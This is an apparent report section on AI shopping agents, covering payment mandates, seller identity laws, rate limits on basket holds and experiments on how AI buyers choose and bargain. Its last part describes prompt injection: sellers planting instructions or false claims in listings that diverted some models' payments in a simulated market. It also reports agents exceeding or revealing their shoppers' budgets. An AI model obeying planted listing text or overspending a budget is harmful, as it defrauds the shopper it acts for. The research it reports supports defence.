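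Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses mandates to record what the shopper wanted to buy, which a spending limit does not show. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, approving one particular basket. A shopper who is present at checkout approves the closed mandates directly.

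AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes planted text for an instruction, and so treats every agent as a potential attacker. The agent may draft a mandate, but the screen where the shopper approves it must run on ordinary code with no language model, and so must the checks that companies perform on mandates.

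Mastercard worked with Google on a related record called Verifiable Intent. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, explains that the record links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase, and that Mastercard planned to add it to Agent Pay within months. In April 2026 both companies contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops standards for signing in without passwords. The Alliance is using them as starting points for its own specifications.

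### One order, from mandate to payment

Suppose a shopper wants one pair of running shoes, in red or blue, for no more than $60 including tax and delivery. The shopper would buy from either of two shops and does not want to wait for a sale. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the order could go as follows.

1. The agent repeats the task back to the shopper and drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the product codes of the red and blue shoes, a quantity of one, and the two shops. The payment mandate sets the $60 maximum, names the card and refers to the checkout mandate.
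2. The approval screen shows both to the shopper, who confirms with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs them. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies it cannot use it without the agent's private key.
3. The shopper leaves. On Thursday one shop cuts the blue pair to $60 in total. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed statement of the goods and the price.
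4. The agent signs two closed mandates, one to accept that basket and one to pay that shop $60. Both include a hash, a short code computed from the shop's statement. If anyone alters the statement, the code no longer matches.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the shopper's digital wallet. The wallet checks the signatures, the shop, the card and the limit, then releases a payment token.
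6. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandates. The shop checks that the basket is unchanged and that the blue shoes are on the shopper's list, and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token is for this basket and charges the card. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

If tax had brought the total to $64.80, the wallet should have refused at step 5. It could return an error that brings the shopper back to approve the final basket in person.

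These checks limit the damage a manipulated agent can do, but they do not ensure that it chooses well. An agent that has read a planted instruction can still pick the worse of two acceptable shoes, or it might try to buy a pair from each shop, at a cost of $120. Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to sign overlapping purchases. The wallet or the card network may reject them, but neither is required to.

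Version 0.2 also has some ambiguities. The documentation defines the maximum price in cents, but one of its examples reads 100.50, which is not a whole number of cents. Two companies that read the rule differently could disagree about the limit by a factor of a hundred. It is also unclear who the merchant is on a marketplace. A mandate that names eBay does not restrict which eBay seller supplies the shoes. The protocol lets developers define new conditions, so a marketplace could add one for individual sellers.

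The shopper can sign the mandate with a credential that a bank or another issuer has placed on their phone, or the agent's supplier can sign it after getting the shopper's approval. If the supplier signs, the shop must rely on the supplier's claim that the shopper approved, so it needs to know which suppliers to trust. AP2 leaves identifying agents to other protocols, so a shop could pair it with Web Bot Auth.

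| Mechanism | Is it software? | Whose software? | Which principal? | What is authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Only if the sender is honest | Only if the sender is honest | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes, if the agent signs | Whoever holds a key from a known address | No | No |
| Visa's protocol | Yes, if the agent signs | An agent that Visa has approved | Customer details, with consent | Browsing or paying |
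| Mastercard's agent token | Yes, to the payment companies | The agent that holds the token | The cardholder | Spending up to a limit |
| AP2 mandates | Left to other protocols | Left to other protocols | The person who approved the mandate | Goods, shops, price and dates |

None of the five can show that an unsigned visitor is a person. On Forter's network, agents placed most of their late-November orders through shops' ordinary pages, where a merchant often receives neither a signature nor a mandate.

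### What the law requires of sellers

Marketplaces know more about their sellers, partly because the law requires them to collect information. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act, which has applied since June 2023, covers sellers who, within any 12 months of the past two years, made at least 200 sales of new or unused goods on a marketplace and took at least $5,000 from them. The marketplace must collect a covered seller's bank details, tax number and contact details within ten days, and verify them within another ten. Once the seller takes $20,000 a year on the site, the marketplace must also give buyers the seller's name, address and a means of contact. It must suspend sellers who fail to provide the required information after a warning.

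The Act covers only sellers who meet both thresholds. Someone who sells 150 new phones at $400 each takes in $60,000 but is not covered, because 150 sales are too few to meet the first threshold. The operator only has to count sales whose payments it processes, so cash deals arranged on Facebook Marketplace do not bring a seller within the Act.

Article 30 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to check a business before it may start selling, however much it sells. The marketplace operator must obtain the trader's name and contact details, a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent, payment account details, any trade registration number, and a promise to offer only lawful products. It must then make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable, for example against official databases. The rule exempts most small marketplace operators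 and does not cover private individuals who sell their old clothes.

Both laws help a buyer or an investigator find a business after a sale goes wrong, but neither requires the business to disclose what software runs its shop. A verified merchant could have 30 agents answering customers under 30 names, and the marketplace operator would need only one set of documents. The owner of three companies could verify each of them and offer the same kettle at $41, $42 and $45. A buyer agent comparing the offers would see three competitors, even though one agent might be setting all the prices.

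Agents also make it easier for sellers to stay below the American threshold. A seller can split 950 sales across five accounts with 190 each, and software can manage five sets of listings and messages as easily as one. A marketplace operator can look for shared bank accounts or devices, but identity checks on individual accounts won't reveal these links.

### Identifiers for agents, credentials for people

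One remedy is to give agents their own identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for particular instances of an AI system, meaning its separate running copies. An identifier could lead to information such as a record of past incidents. On a marketplace, a merchant might register agents 1 to 30 under its verified account. If agent 12 began sending buyers false delivery dates, the marketplace operator could stop that agent and leave the other 29 working. The operator would also know that all 30 belonged to the same merchant.

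Registration depends on merchants declaring their agents. An undeclared agent that signs in with the merchant's ordinary password looks like a member of staff, and several copies of an agent can share one identifier. The marketplace operator would also need a rule for when a changed agent counts as a new one. If a merchant replaces the language model behind an agent, the agent's past good conduct may be a poor guide to how it will behave.

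An identifier that is easy to create also invites a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to evade a rule or distort a rating. Douceur named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that such attacks are practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. Web Bot Auth is not designed to prevent them. A supplier can abandon an address with a bad record and start again at another, and the draft lets it publish key files at many addresses on one website. If eBay allowed each address ten purchases of a scarce watch, a reseller could create a hundred addresses and buy a thousand watches. eBay would do better to attach the limit to something harder to duplicate, such as a verified account or a person.

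*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, proposes a credential that would let a site count people without learning their names. An issuer, perhaps a government, would check that an applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials, then put one on their phone. When the person opened an eBay account, the phone would prove mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. eBay would receive a pseudonym that stays the same whenever that person returns. Depop would receive a different one, so the two sites could not match their customers by pseudonym.

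eBay could then limit each person to two watches, however many agents they send. The limit would be approximate, because someone with credentials from three issuers could appear as three people unless eBay accepted only one of the issuers. The credential would not show whether a person or an agent was at the keyboard. A shopper could lend it to an agent to show that somebody stands behind the order, but the shop would still need a mandate to know what that person had approved.

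### Stolen and rented identities

A thief with an agent's private key can sign as that agent. The supplier can remove the matching public key from its file, but shops keep stored copies, and the draft provides no way to warn them that a key has become unsafe. The draft's sample file lets shops store it for a day, so a stolen key might keep working for a day after the supplier removes the public key. Shorter storage times reduce that risk but require shops to fetch the file more often.

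Renting accounts is harder to stop because the real owner cooperates. A seller who rents out an established account still has a valid tax number, and may forward the sales proceeds to the renter from a bank account that passes every check. People can also sell personhood credentials. CoinDesk reported in 2023 that people in China were buying credentials for Worldcoin, a project that scans irises to establish that each user is unique.

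Defenders of these schemes can answer that a costly identity deters fraud even if it is for sale. If a credential rents for $30, a thousand fake customers cost $30,000, whereas a thousand email addresses cost almost nothing. That expense would make it unprofitable to hoard $20 toys, though perhaps not expensive watches. Issuers can also make credentials expire and require a new face or fingerprint check, so the renter has to keep going back to the owner. An owner who rents out a seller account also risks losing the reputation attached to it.

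### The loss of anonymity

Meunier and Major advise against giving a key to an individual human, because every shop that saw the key could track that person across the web. A key for a company or a type of agent reveals less. AP2 similarly lets the agent reveal only the parts of a mandate that a particular company needs. The shop that sells the blue shoes doesn't need to learn which other shop was on the list, and the $60 maximum goes to the payment companies.

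This protection weakens when one company plays several roles, as AP2 allows. A marketplace that processes its own payments could see that a shopper who paid $52 was willing to pay $60, and use that information in later sales. Mastercard's certification rules go further by requiring agents to pass on the shopper's constraints. A shop needs some of this information to fill the order correctly, but it does not need to know the most the customer would pay.

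Sellers can lose privacy too. The INFORM Act lets a marketplace operator withhold a seller's street address if the seller works from home and has no separate business address. Personhood credentials would reveal less to the marketplace than a passport does, but whoever issues them would still have to check a passport or scan an eye. People without the right documents could be shut out of shops that previously didn't require identification.

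### Who keeps the list

Shops cannot investigate every agent, so many will rely on lists kept by others. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes merchants or their service providers checking signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. Cloudflare plans a setting that lets every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass a site's other bot defences. If enough shops switch it on, an agent that neither network has approved could lose access to much of online retail without any shop having reviewed it.

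The companies that help set standards for AI agents have their own commercial interests. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), which discusses payments between companies, the most valuable position is shifting to those who determine what the software may do. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* notes that the donation also helps keep Google at the centre of the field. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO Alliance's payments group, and members from Amazon, Google and Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, co-chair another of its groups. Amazon is therefore helping to shape common standards while it keeps Meta's agent out of its own store.

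Any company can implement these open standards, which helps a small developer write compatible software but does not get the developer's agent onto Visa's list. Web Bot Auth handles this problem better, since a new agent can publish a key and earn trust from one shop at a time without anybody's approval. However, it protects poorly against Sybil attacks, because a fraudster can publish keys just as freely.

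AP2 can reduce the dependence on lists of agents. If the shopper signs the mandate with their own credential, a shop can accept an order from an agent it doesn't recognize, as long as it trusts the credential's issuer. This shifts power to the issuers, but a bank that has already checked its customer has less reason to care which company's agent that customer uses. Marketplaces could limit the issuers' power by accepting credentials from several of them and giving rejected agents a reason and a way to appeal.

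## Limits on how fast and how much agents may act

An agent that signs its requests and acts for a verified shopper can still spoil a market for everyone else by doing an ordinary thing too often. As Apetrei's article on eBay points out, retail sites are designed around the limitations of human shoppers. A person who wants to stop others from buying a coat has to return to the page every few minutes and eventually needs sleep, but Muse can keep going. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reported that it keeps working after the user closes the app. Rate limits, which cap how often an account or program may do something in a given time, are the usual substitute for human fatigue.

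### How a token bucket works

Many websites set their limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. The server keeps a count of tokens for each account. The count has a maximum, called the capacity, and rises at a fixed refill rate until it gets there. Every action has a cost. If the account has enough tokens, the server deducts the cost and carries out the action. If not, it refuses, and it can tell the program how long to wait. The count at any moment is:

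tokens now = the smaller of (capacity) and (tokens before + refill rate × time elapsed)

The maximum number of actions an account can perform in any period is therefore (capacity + refill rate × length of the period) ÷ amount used per action. The capacity allows a short burst, and the refill rate sets the long-run pace.

Suppose a shop sets a capacity of 60 tokens and a refill rate of one token a second, and each request uses one token. A shopper can send 60 requests at once and about 3,600 an hour after that. A program copying the catalogue at ten requests a second runs out of tokens in about seven seconds.

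This bucket limits requests, the messages a browser sends to the server, and opening a single page can take dozens of them. An operator can instead limit actions that matter to the market, such as adding an item to a basket or making an offer. It can also limit outcomes, such as how long a coat can be kept off sale or how many concert seats one buyer can get. Request limits protect the servers and are the easiest to install, because a filter in front of the shop can apply them without information about what the shop sells. Outcome limits target harm most directly, but the operator has to decide which harm to measure and often has to work out which accounts belong to the same buyer.

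### Ten listings at The RealReal

When a shopper puts an item in the basket at The RealReal, nobody else can buy it for 20 minutes. The site limits the hold because it has only one of each item, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In October 2026 Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, asked Muse to put the ten newest listings from her favourite brand in a basket, and to put them back whenever the holds expired. She did not intend to buy any, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026). The listings stayed off sale for much of the day, with short gaps, until Sato stopped the test. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) stresses that Muse was following her instructions, and that the test did not prove that any other shopper had lost a purchase. Meta responded that Muse asks for permission before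 buying, but this safeguard did not apply because Muse never bought anything. Mandates and card limits would not have prevented the holds either, since they involve no payment.

An agent that renews its hold on ten items every 20 minutes makes only 30 basket additions an hour. Even if each addition took 20 requests, the agent would use 600 of the 3,600 requests the example bucket allows each hour. Over a day it would withhold up to 240 item-hours, where one item-hour is one item off sale for one hour. Requiring more tokens per addition doesn't solve the problem. Each addition would have to use more than 120 tokens to bring the pace below 30 an hour, and the bucket holds only 60, so nobody could add anything.

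A separate bucket for holds works better. With a capacity of ten and a refill of one token an hour, a shopper could still fill a basket with ten things at once, but an agent could renew only 24 holds a day after that, or 8 item-hours at 20 minutes each. A simpler rule would allow each account one hold per item per day, so an account that held ten items for 20 minutes each would use about 3.3 item-hours. However, a day contains 72 periods of 20 minutes, so 72 accounts taking turns could still hold all ten items all day, for the full 240 item-hours. The rule therefore depends on how well identity checks stop one person from using many accounts. At $30 each, 72 rented personhood credentials would cost a hoarder $2,160.

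The operator can avoid that dependence by applying the limit to each item. Suppose shoppers could hold a coat for a combined total of two hours a day, after which it went to whoever paid first. A hoarder would then gain nothing from extra accounts. The hoarder could still use up the two hours, but other shoppers would lose only the convenience of a hold and could still buy the coat.

| Rule | Most that one account can withhold from ten items | Accounts needed to withhold all ten all day |
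|---|---|---|
| General request limit | 240 item-hours a day | 1 |
| Separate bucket for holds | 8 item-hours a day, after the first day | 30 |
| One hold per item per account per day | 3.3 item-hours a day | 72 |
| Two hours of holds per item per day, shared by all accounts | 20 item-hours a day | No number is enough |
| No holds before payment | None | No number is enough |

Some shops already use the last rule. The Walk in Wardrobe's *What is the policy for securing items in my online shopping basket?* explains that, to be fair to all shoppers, the shop reserves nothing until checkout is complete. Someone may therefore lose a dress while typing in a card number. CartGenie, which supplies shop software, starts a 15-minute hold when the customer clicks the checkout button, which protects people sent to PayPal or Klarna to pay. An agent could presumably keep renewing the hold by clicking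 the button again, unless the shop also limited restarts.

According to A.S.Adventure's *How long will an item be reserved for me*, the retailer holds items in a shopper's basket for 15 minutes, and the hold restarts for the entire basket each time the shopper adds a new item. An agent that added something cheap every 14 minutes, a little over four additions an hour, could stop other shoppers from buying anything in its basket. This matters more when the shop has only one of an item than when it has 30.

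The RealReal chose to restrict agents. Its chief technology officer, Luke Friang, had told The Verge that outside agents could keep browsing, signing in and interacting with the site, subject to protections against harmful automation. Days later, the company said it would make it harder for them to log in, add items to baskets and check out (Yildirim, 2026, *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents*). Neither account mentions any change to the 20-minute rule. Blocking agents is probably quicker than redesigning the basket, and it also covers other abuses. But it turns away agents making real purchases, and a person can still set an alarm and renew a hold by hand. Users have also found ways around blocks at sites such as eBay, according to Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026).

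Agents can keep stock from other buyers even when their users mean no harm. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents by late October, according to figures from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited by Yildirim. If one in 10,000 of them asked Muse to keep ten items in a basket until payday, 1,000 agents would withhold 10,000 items.

### Charges, caps and delays

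A shop could charge for holds, say $1 each, and take the dollar off the price if the shopper buys. Sato's ten listings, renewed all day, would then cost $720, and spreading the holds over 72 accounts would save nothing. The shop would have to charge from the first hold, because if each account got ten free holds a day, those 72 accounts would pay nothing. A flat dollar is also a weak deterrent for expensive goods. A reseller with an $8,000 handbag might pay $72 a day to keep the only similar one off sale. A charge of 0.1 per cent of the price would raise that to $576. Unlike a deposit, which a buyer forfeits only for misbehaving, the charge also falls on honest shoppers who decide not to buy.

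On sites where people haggle, the other side's time is often the scarce resource. If an agent looking for one used bicycle writes to 200 sellers and each spends three minutes replying, they spend ten hours in total on one shopper's search. A cap on new conversations would prevent this without cutting off those already under way. A cap of five open offers would also do little to hinder a sincere buyer, who could make another offer whenever one was refused.

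Spending ceilings protect shoppers from their own agents but do little for anyone else. An agent with a ceiling of $500 a day can still reserve $50,000 worth of coats without buying them. An agent usually has to ask the shopper before it exceeds the ceiling. Shoppers may stop reading these requests if they come too often, so the ceiling should be high enough that only unusual purchases reach it.

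A cooling-off delay, in which the shop waits before dispatching an agent's order, gives the shopper time to notice a mistake and cancel. On a site with only one of each item, the delay also acts as a hold, because nobody else can buy the item in the meantime. An hour's delay would last three times as long as a hold on The RealReal. An agent could also extend it by repeatedly cancelling and reordering, so the operator would need to cap cancellations as well.

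### Batching orders

Batching removes the reward for being fast, whereas the limits above all slow agents down. The operator collects the orders that arrive during a fixed period and treats them as simultaneous. If eBay sold 50 scarce watches at a fixed price and drew the winners from everyone who ordered between noon and 12.10, an agent that ordered in the first tenth of a second would have the same chance as a person who ordered at 12.08. Some economists have proposed batching for stock exchanges, where firms spend heavily to trade a fraction of a second sooner.

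A draw favors whoever enters the most times, though. If 1,000 people enter once each and a reseller enters with 1,000 accounts, the reseller can expect to win 25 of the 50 watches. An auction avoids this because extra bids from the same person don't raise their chance of winning, but the watches then go to whoever can pay the most. Batching also makes little sense for items the shop has plenty of, such as kettles.

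A limit on speed may be more useful where sellers' agents compete to answer a buyer. AI buyers tend to favour the first offer they receive, so a merchant with faster software can win with a worse offer. A marketplace could collect replies for ten minutes and deliver them together in random order. The buyer would wait slightly longer, but sellers who answer by hand would have time to reply.

### The BOTS Act

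American law already protects one kind of purchase limit. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, forbids anyone to bypass the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits on how many seats each customer may buy. It also forbids reselling tickets that the reseller knows were obtained this way. The Act leaves the limits themselves to the seller. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can enforce it.

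The law's focus on evasion makes it a promising model for governing agents. Amazon's hacking claims against Perplexity failed because of who had "accessed" a computer, whereas a case about a purchase limit can depend on whether somebody evaded it. The FTC is testing this approach in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), which accuses Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, of violating the Act. The FTC says the events included Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics* describes the alleged methods, which included disguising network addresses and using SIM boxes, devices that hold many phone SIM cards, to receive verification codes for the broker's accounts. If the allegations are true, requiring a phone number for each account is a poor defence against a Sybil attack.

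The broker denies using bots. In its own suit, Key Investment Group (2025) argued that the FTC's reading made the Act unconstitutionally vague for resellers like itself. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the FTC's case, because the law is not just about bots, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*. The constitutional challenge was still pending in May. If the judge's reading holds, it should not matter whether a person, a script or an AI agent operated the accounts.

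Enforcement has been rare and the penalties light. The first case came in 2021, against three groups of brokers that had resold tickets for an estimated $26.1 million. The fines in that settlement came to $31.6 million, according to The Verge, but regulators suspended all but $3.7 million because the brokers could not pay. The suit against Key Investment Group was only the second in nearly a decade, according to the National Consumers League, an advocacy group.

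Two more cases followed in 2026. Elite Events and Tickets, a Georgia broker, must pay $300,000 over allegations involving millions of dollars' worth of tickets (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). It allegedly used many intermediaries and proxies (Law360, *Ticket Broker Pays $300K To Settle Concert Resale Claims*). In October, the FTC sued a much larger broker, REPS & Company (*FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics*, 2026). The government accuses REPS of using thousands of accounts to buy more than 18 million tickets and making $120 million by reselling them (WSOC-TV, *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes*, 2026). If both numbers are right, REPS made less than $7 a ticket, and a small charge on each account or order might have deterred it more effectively than a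 lawsuit years later.

The Act also depends on ticket sellers wanting to enforce their limits. According to the FTC's complaint, as reported by PYMNTS, Ticketmaster had by 2018 flagged brokers with thousands of accounts, but warned internally that tighter enforcement could have a "serious negative economic impact."

Another approach is to remove the profit from hoarding. Shearer (2026) argues in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* that regulators should treat resale above face value as an unfair practice. A broker who cannot sell at a profit has no reason to evade a purchase limit. Such a rule would not stop a rival seller who wants to keep a handbag off the market, or a shopper who is waiting for payday. The BOTS Act does not cover handbags either, and if it were extended to all goods, a parent who opened a second account to buy one more scarce toy might be breaking federal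 law.

### What limits cost honest users

Under a quantity limit, a school buying 40 calculators or a shop restocking from eBay can be mistaken for a hoarder. An operator can raise the limits for accounts that usually pay for what they hold, though this puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Limits by network address are even less precise. If many Muse agents reach a shop from the same few addresses in Meta's cloud, one hoarder could use up the allowance shared by thousands of ordinary customers.

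Disabled shoppers may have more to lose, because those who cannot use a mouse or who find crowded pages hard to follow may rely on an agent for exactly the steps that The RealReal has made harder. An exemption for people who declare a disability would force them to tell a shop about their health, and hoarders could claim it too. Changing the hold rule would have avoided the problem, because a limit of two hours per coat applies equally however the shopper operates the site. Shoppers who need longer than 20 minutes could have one extension on request, without giving a reason.

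Limits can both protect and hurt small sellers. Someone with a single coat to sell suffers most from a day of false holds. But a one-person business with 5,000 listings depends on software for work that a larger rival gives to staff. At one edit every ten seconds, correcting the delivery times on all those listings would take nearly 14 hours. A token bucket that holds 5,000 edits and refills slowly would let the merchant finish at once but not make that many edits every hour. Price changes may need separate rules, because limits on them also affect how sellers' software competes.

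Merchants can plan around a limit only if the operator publishes it. But abusers can then see how much they can do without being stopped, which is a reason to keep some fraud checks secret. That reason is weaker for a cap on holds, because a cap of two hours per coat works just as well when everyone knows about it.

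## How AI buyers choose, and how sellers can steer them

Shops use shelf position, labels and wording to influence what people buy. These also affect an AI agent's choices, though not always in the same way, and two agents may respond differently to the same page. Since 2025, researchers have measured these effects by having AI models shop in simulated stores and markets. Many of their findings concern things a marketplace operator controls, such as the order of search results.

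### What moves a choice on a product page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They copied listings from Amazon in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and asked a model to choose one product for a typical shopper. Between runs they shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. This let them separate the effect of a label from the effect of the product's quality.

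They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fitted a standard statistical model of choice to the results. Each product gets a score, U, which adds up the contributions of its price, rating, position and labels. The chance that the agent picks product j is then:

P(j) = exp(U of product j) ÷ (the sum of exp(U) over all eight products)

With Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick label added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 2.89. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time is therefore chosen 24.3 per cent of the time. The same label raises that share to 19.9 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 42.6 per cent with Gemini. A Sponsored label lowers it from 10 per cent to between 7.9 and 8.9 per cent, depending on the model.

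All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the first column, Claude towards the middle two and Gemini towards the two on the right, so no single position was best for every agent. The statistical model also gives the price rise that would cancel out each advantage's effect on the seller's share of sales.

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
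| Top row instead of bottom row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| Overall Pick label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

By this measure, a $40 kettle with the Overall Pick label could sell for about $77 without losing any market share among shoppers who use Claude Sonnet 4. The experiment's price changes were fairly small, so the largest figures are probably extrapolations. Even so, the operator assigns the label and sets the order of listings, which gives it more power over these agents than most sellers have.

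The models also made simple mistakes. When eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one in 28.7 per cent of trials.

To see what a seller could gain, Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI model the page and each product's share of sales, and asked it to rewrite one description without inventing features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but a quarter produced large gains, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover. Only one seller rewrote its description in each test, so some of the advantage might disappear if rivals did the same.

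### First offers and long lists

On a product page, the agent chooses among fixed listings. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested a market in which businesses also had agents that could answer questions and make offers. The market had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. To find a restaurant that served a certain dish and had outdoor seating, for example, a customer's agent would search, message businesses, receive offers and pay for one.

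The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price paid. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If a meal usually costs $20, a customer who pays that price gains $20 when the order is right and loses $20 when it is wrong. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when they received the three best matches directly. They did worse when they had to write their own queries and work through pages of keyword results. Raising the number of results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

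The agents also accepted the first offer to arrive 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gives a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. An agent loses nothing by accepting the first of several equally good offers, but a long list makes it more likely that a poor match will reply first.

A business's place in the search results mattered much less in the Microsoft market. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses there, although both had clearly favored certain positions in Allouah and colleagues' shop. One likely reason is that agents in the Microsoft market could question a business before buying. An operator therefore can't assume that a bias measured on one layout will also appear on its own layout.

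### Bargaining between agents

On sites where people haggle, the price depends on the agents as well as the goods. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, cars and houses. They gave both the buyer's and the seller's agent the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, which ranged from below the seller's cost to 20 per cent above retail, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

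Some agents broke their instructions by exceeding their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in 11.8 per cent of cases, compared with 2.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. Some agents with generous budgets revealed them when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Agents with generous budgets also bargained less, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest.

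AP2's spending-limit check would block purchases over budget, but it would not stop an agent with a $120 limit from paying $110 for a $100 camera.

Weaker models got worse deals. Against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators tested, weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer. Weaker sellers lost more, and GPT-3.5 took in 14.1 per cent less than DeepSeek-R1 did as the seller. The average payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so house prices dominate these percentages, which makes them a poor guide to how much extra a weak agent would pay for headphones.

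Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with real goods. In December 2025, the company, which makes the Claude models, set up a classified market for 69 of its employees and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated without further approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

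Every agent in that market used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic ran three more versions in parallel, two of which gave some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four versions, Opus agents earned $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, on an average price of about $20. But people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model they had. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively also set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the instruction had no significant effect on prices.

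The gap of 12 or 13 per cent is large enough to matter to a regular customer, and the ratings suggest that few would notice it. However, the versions with Haiku were simulations, and nobody handed over any goods. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, so they were unusually easy to trade with.

The opening price influences agents as well. In tests in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a camera generally sold for more when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and for less when the buyer made the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that traders on the other side of the market also made first offers closer to the opening offer, though they had no need to match it.

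### What an agent gives away

A shopper who wants good advice has to tell the agent something about themselves, and the agent's questions can reveal how much the shopper would pay. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested this with headphones. The researchers wrote six descriptions of shoppers, from a graduate student to a serious audiophile, and assigned each a maximum price between $50 and $500. The buyer's agent saw the description but not the maximum price. After it had talked to a seller's agent, a third agent read the conversation and estimated that price.

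The estimate rose by an average of $1.00 for every extra dollar in the assigned maximum. In a second version, the buyer's agent received only a dollar budget and an order to keep it secret, and the estimate rose by 21 cents. Removing mentions of the shopper's job, possessions and way of life from the first set of conversations only reduced the rise to 93 cents. An agent shopping for a student weighed a $40 difference, while one shopping for an audiophile asked about sound quality and accepted high prices. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence.

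The maximum prices were the researchers' assumptions about each type of shopper, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part. The experiment therefore shows that one copy of a model can recognise the kind of customer another copy represents, but not that a real graduate student would refuse to pay $60. The researchers suggest putting an anonymising service between buyer and seller, or rotating the shopper's profile, but they tested neither. A marketplace can remove much of the danger by requiring a single posted price for everybody, because a seller then has less use for information about the shopper.

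### How listing text diverts an agent

A language model receives the shopper's request and the text of the page as one stream of words. It cannot always distinguish instructions it should follow from text that merely describes a product. A dishonest seller can exploit this by planting instructions (prompt injection) or making false claims that the agent accepts as evidence. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a set of tests for web agents, assumes that an attacker in an online shop can plausibly control reviews, their ratings, and sellers' product information, but not the payment system or the agent's own software.

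Bansal and colleagues tried both methods in their simulated market. Some businesses falsely claimed awards or large numbers of happy customers, some spread alarming stories about their rivals, and others planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the more forceful planted instructions had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

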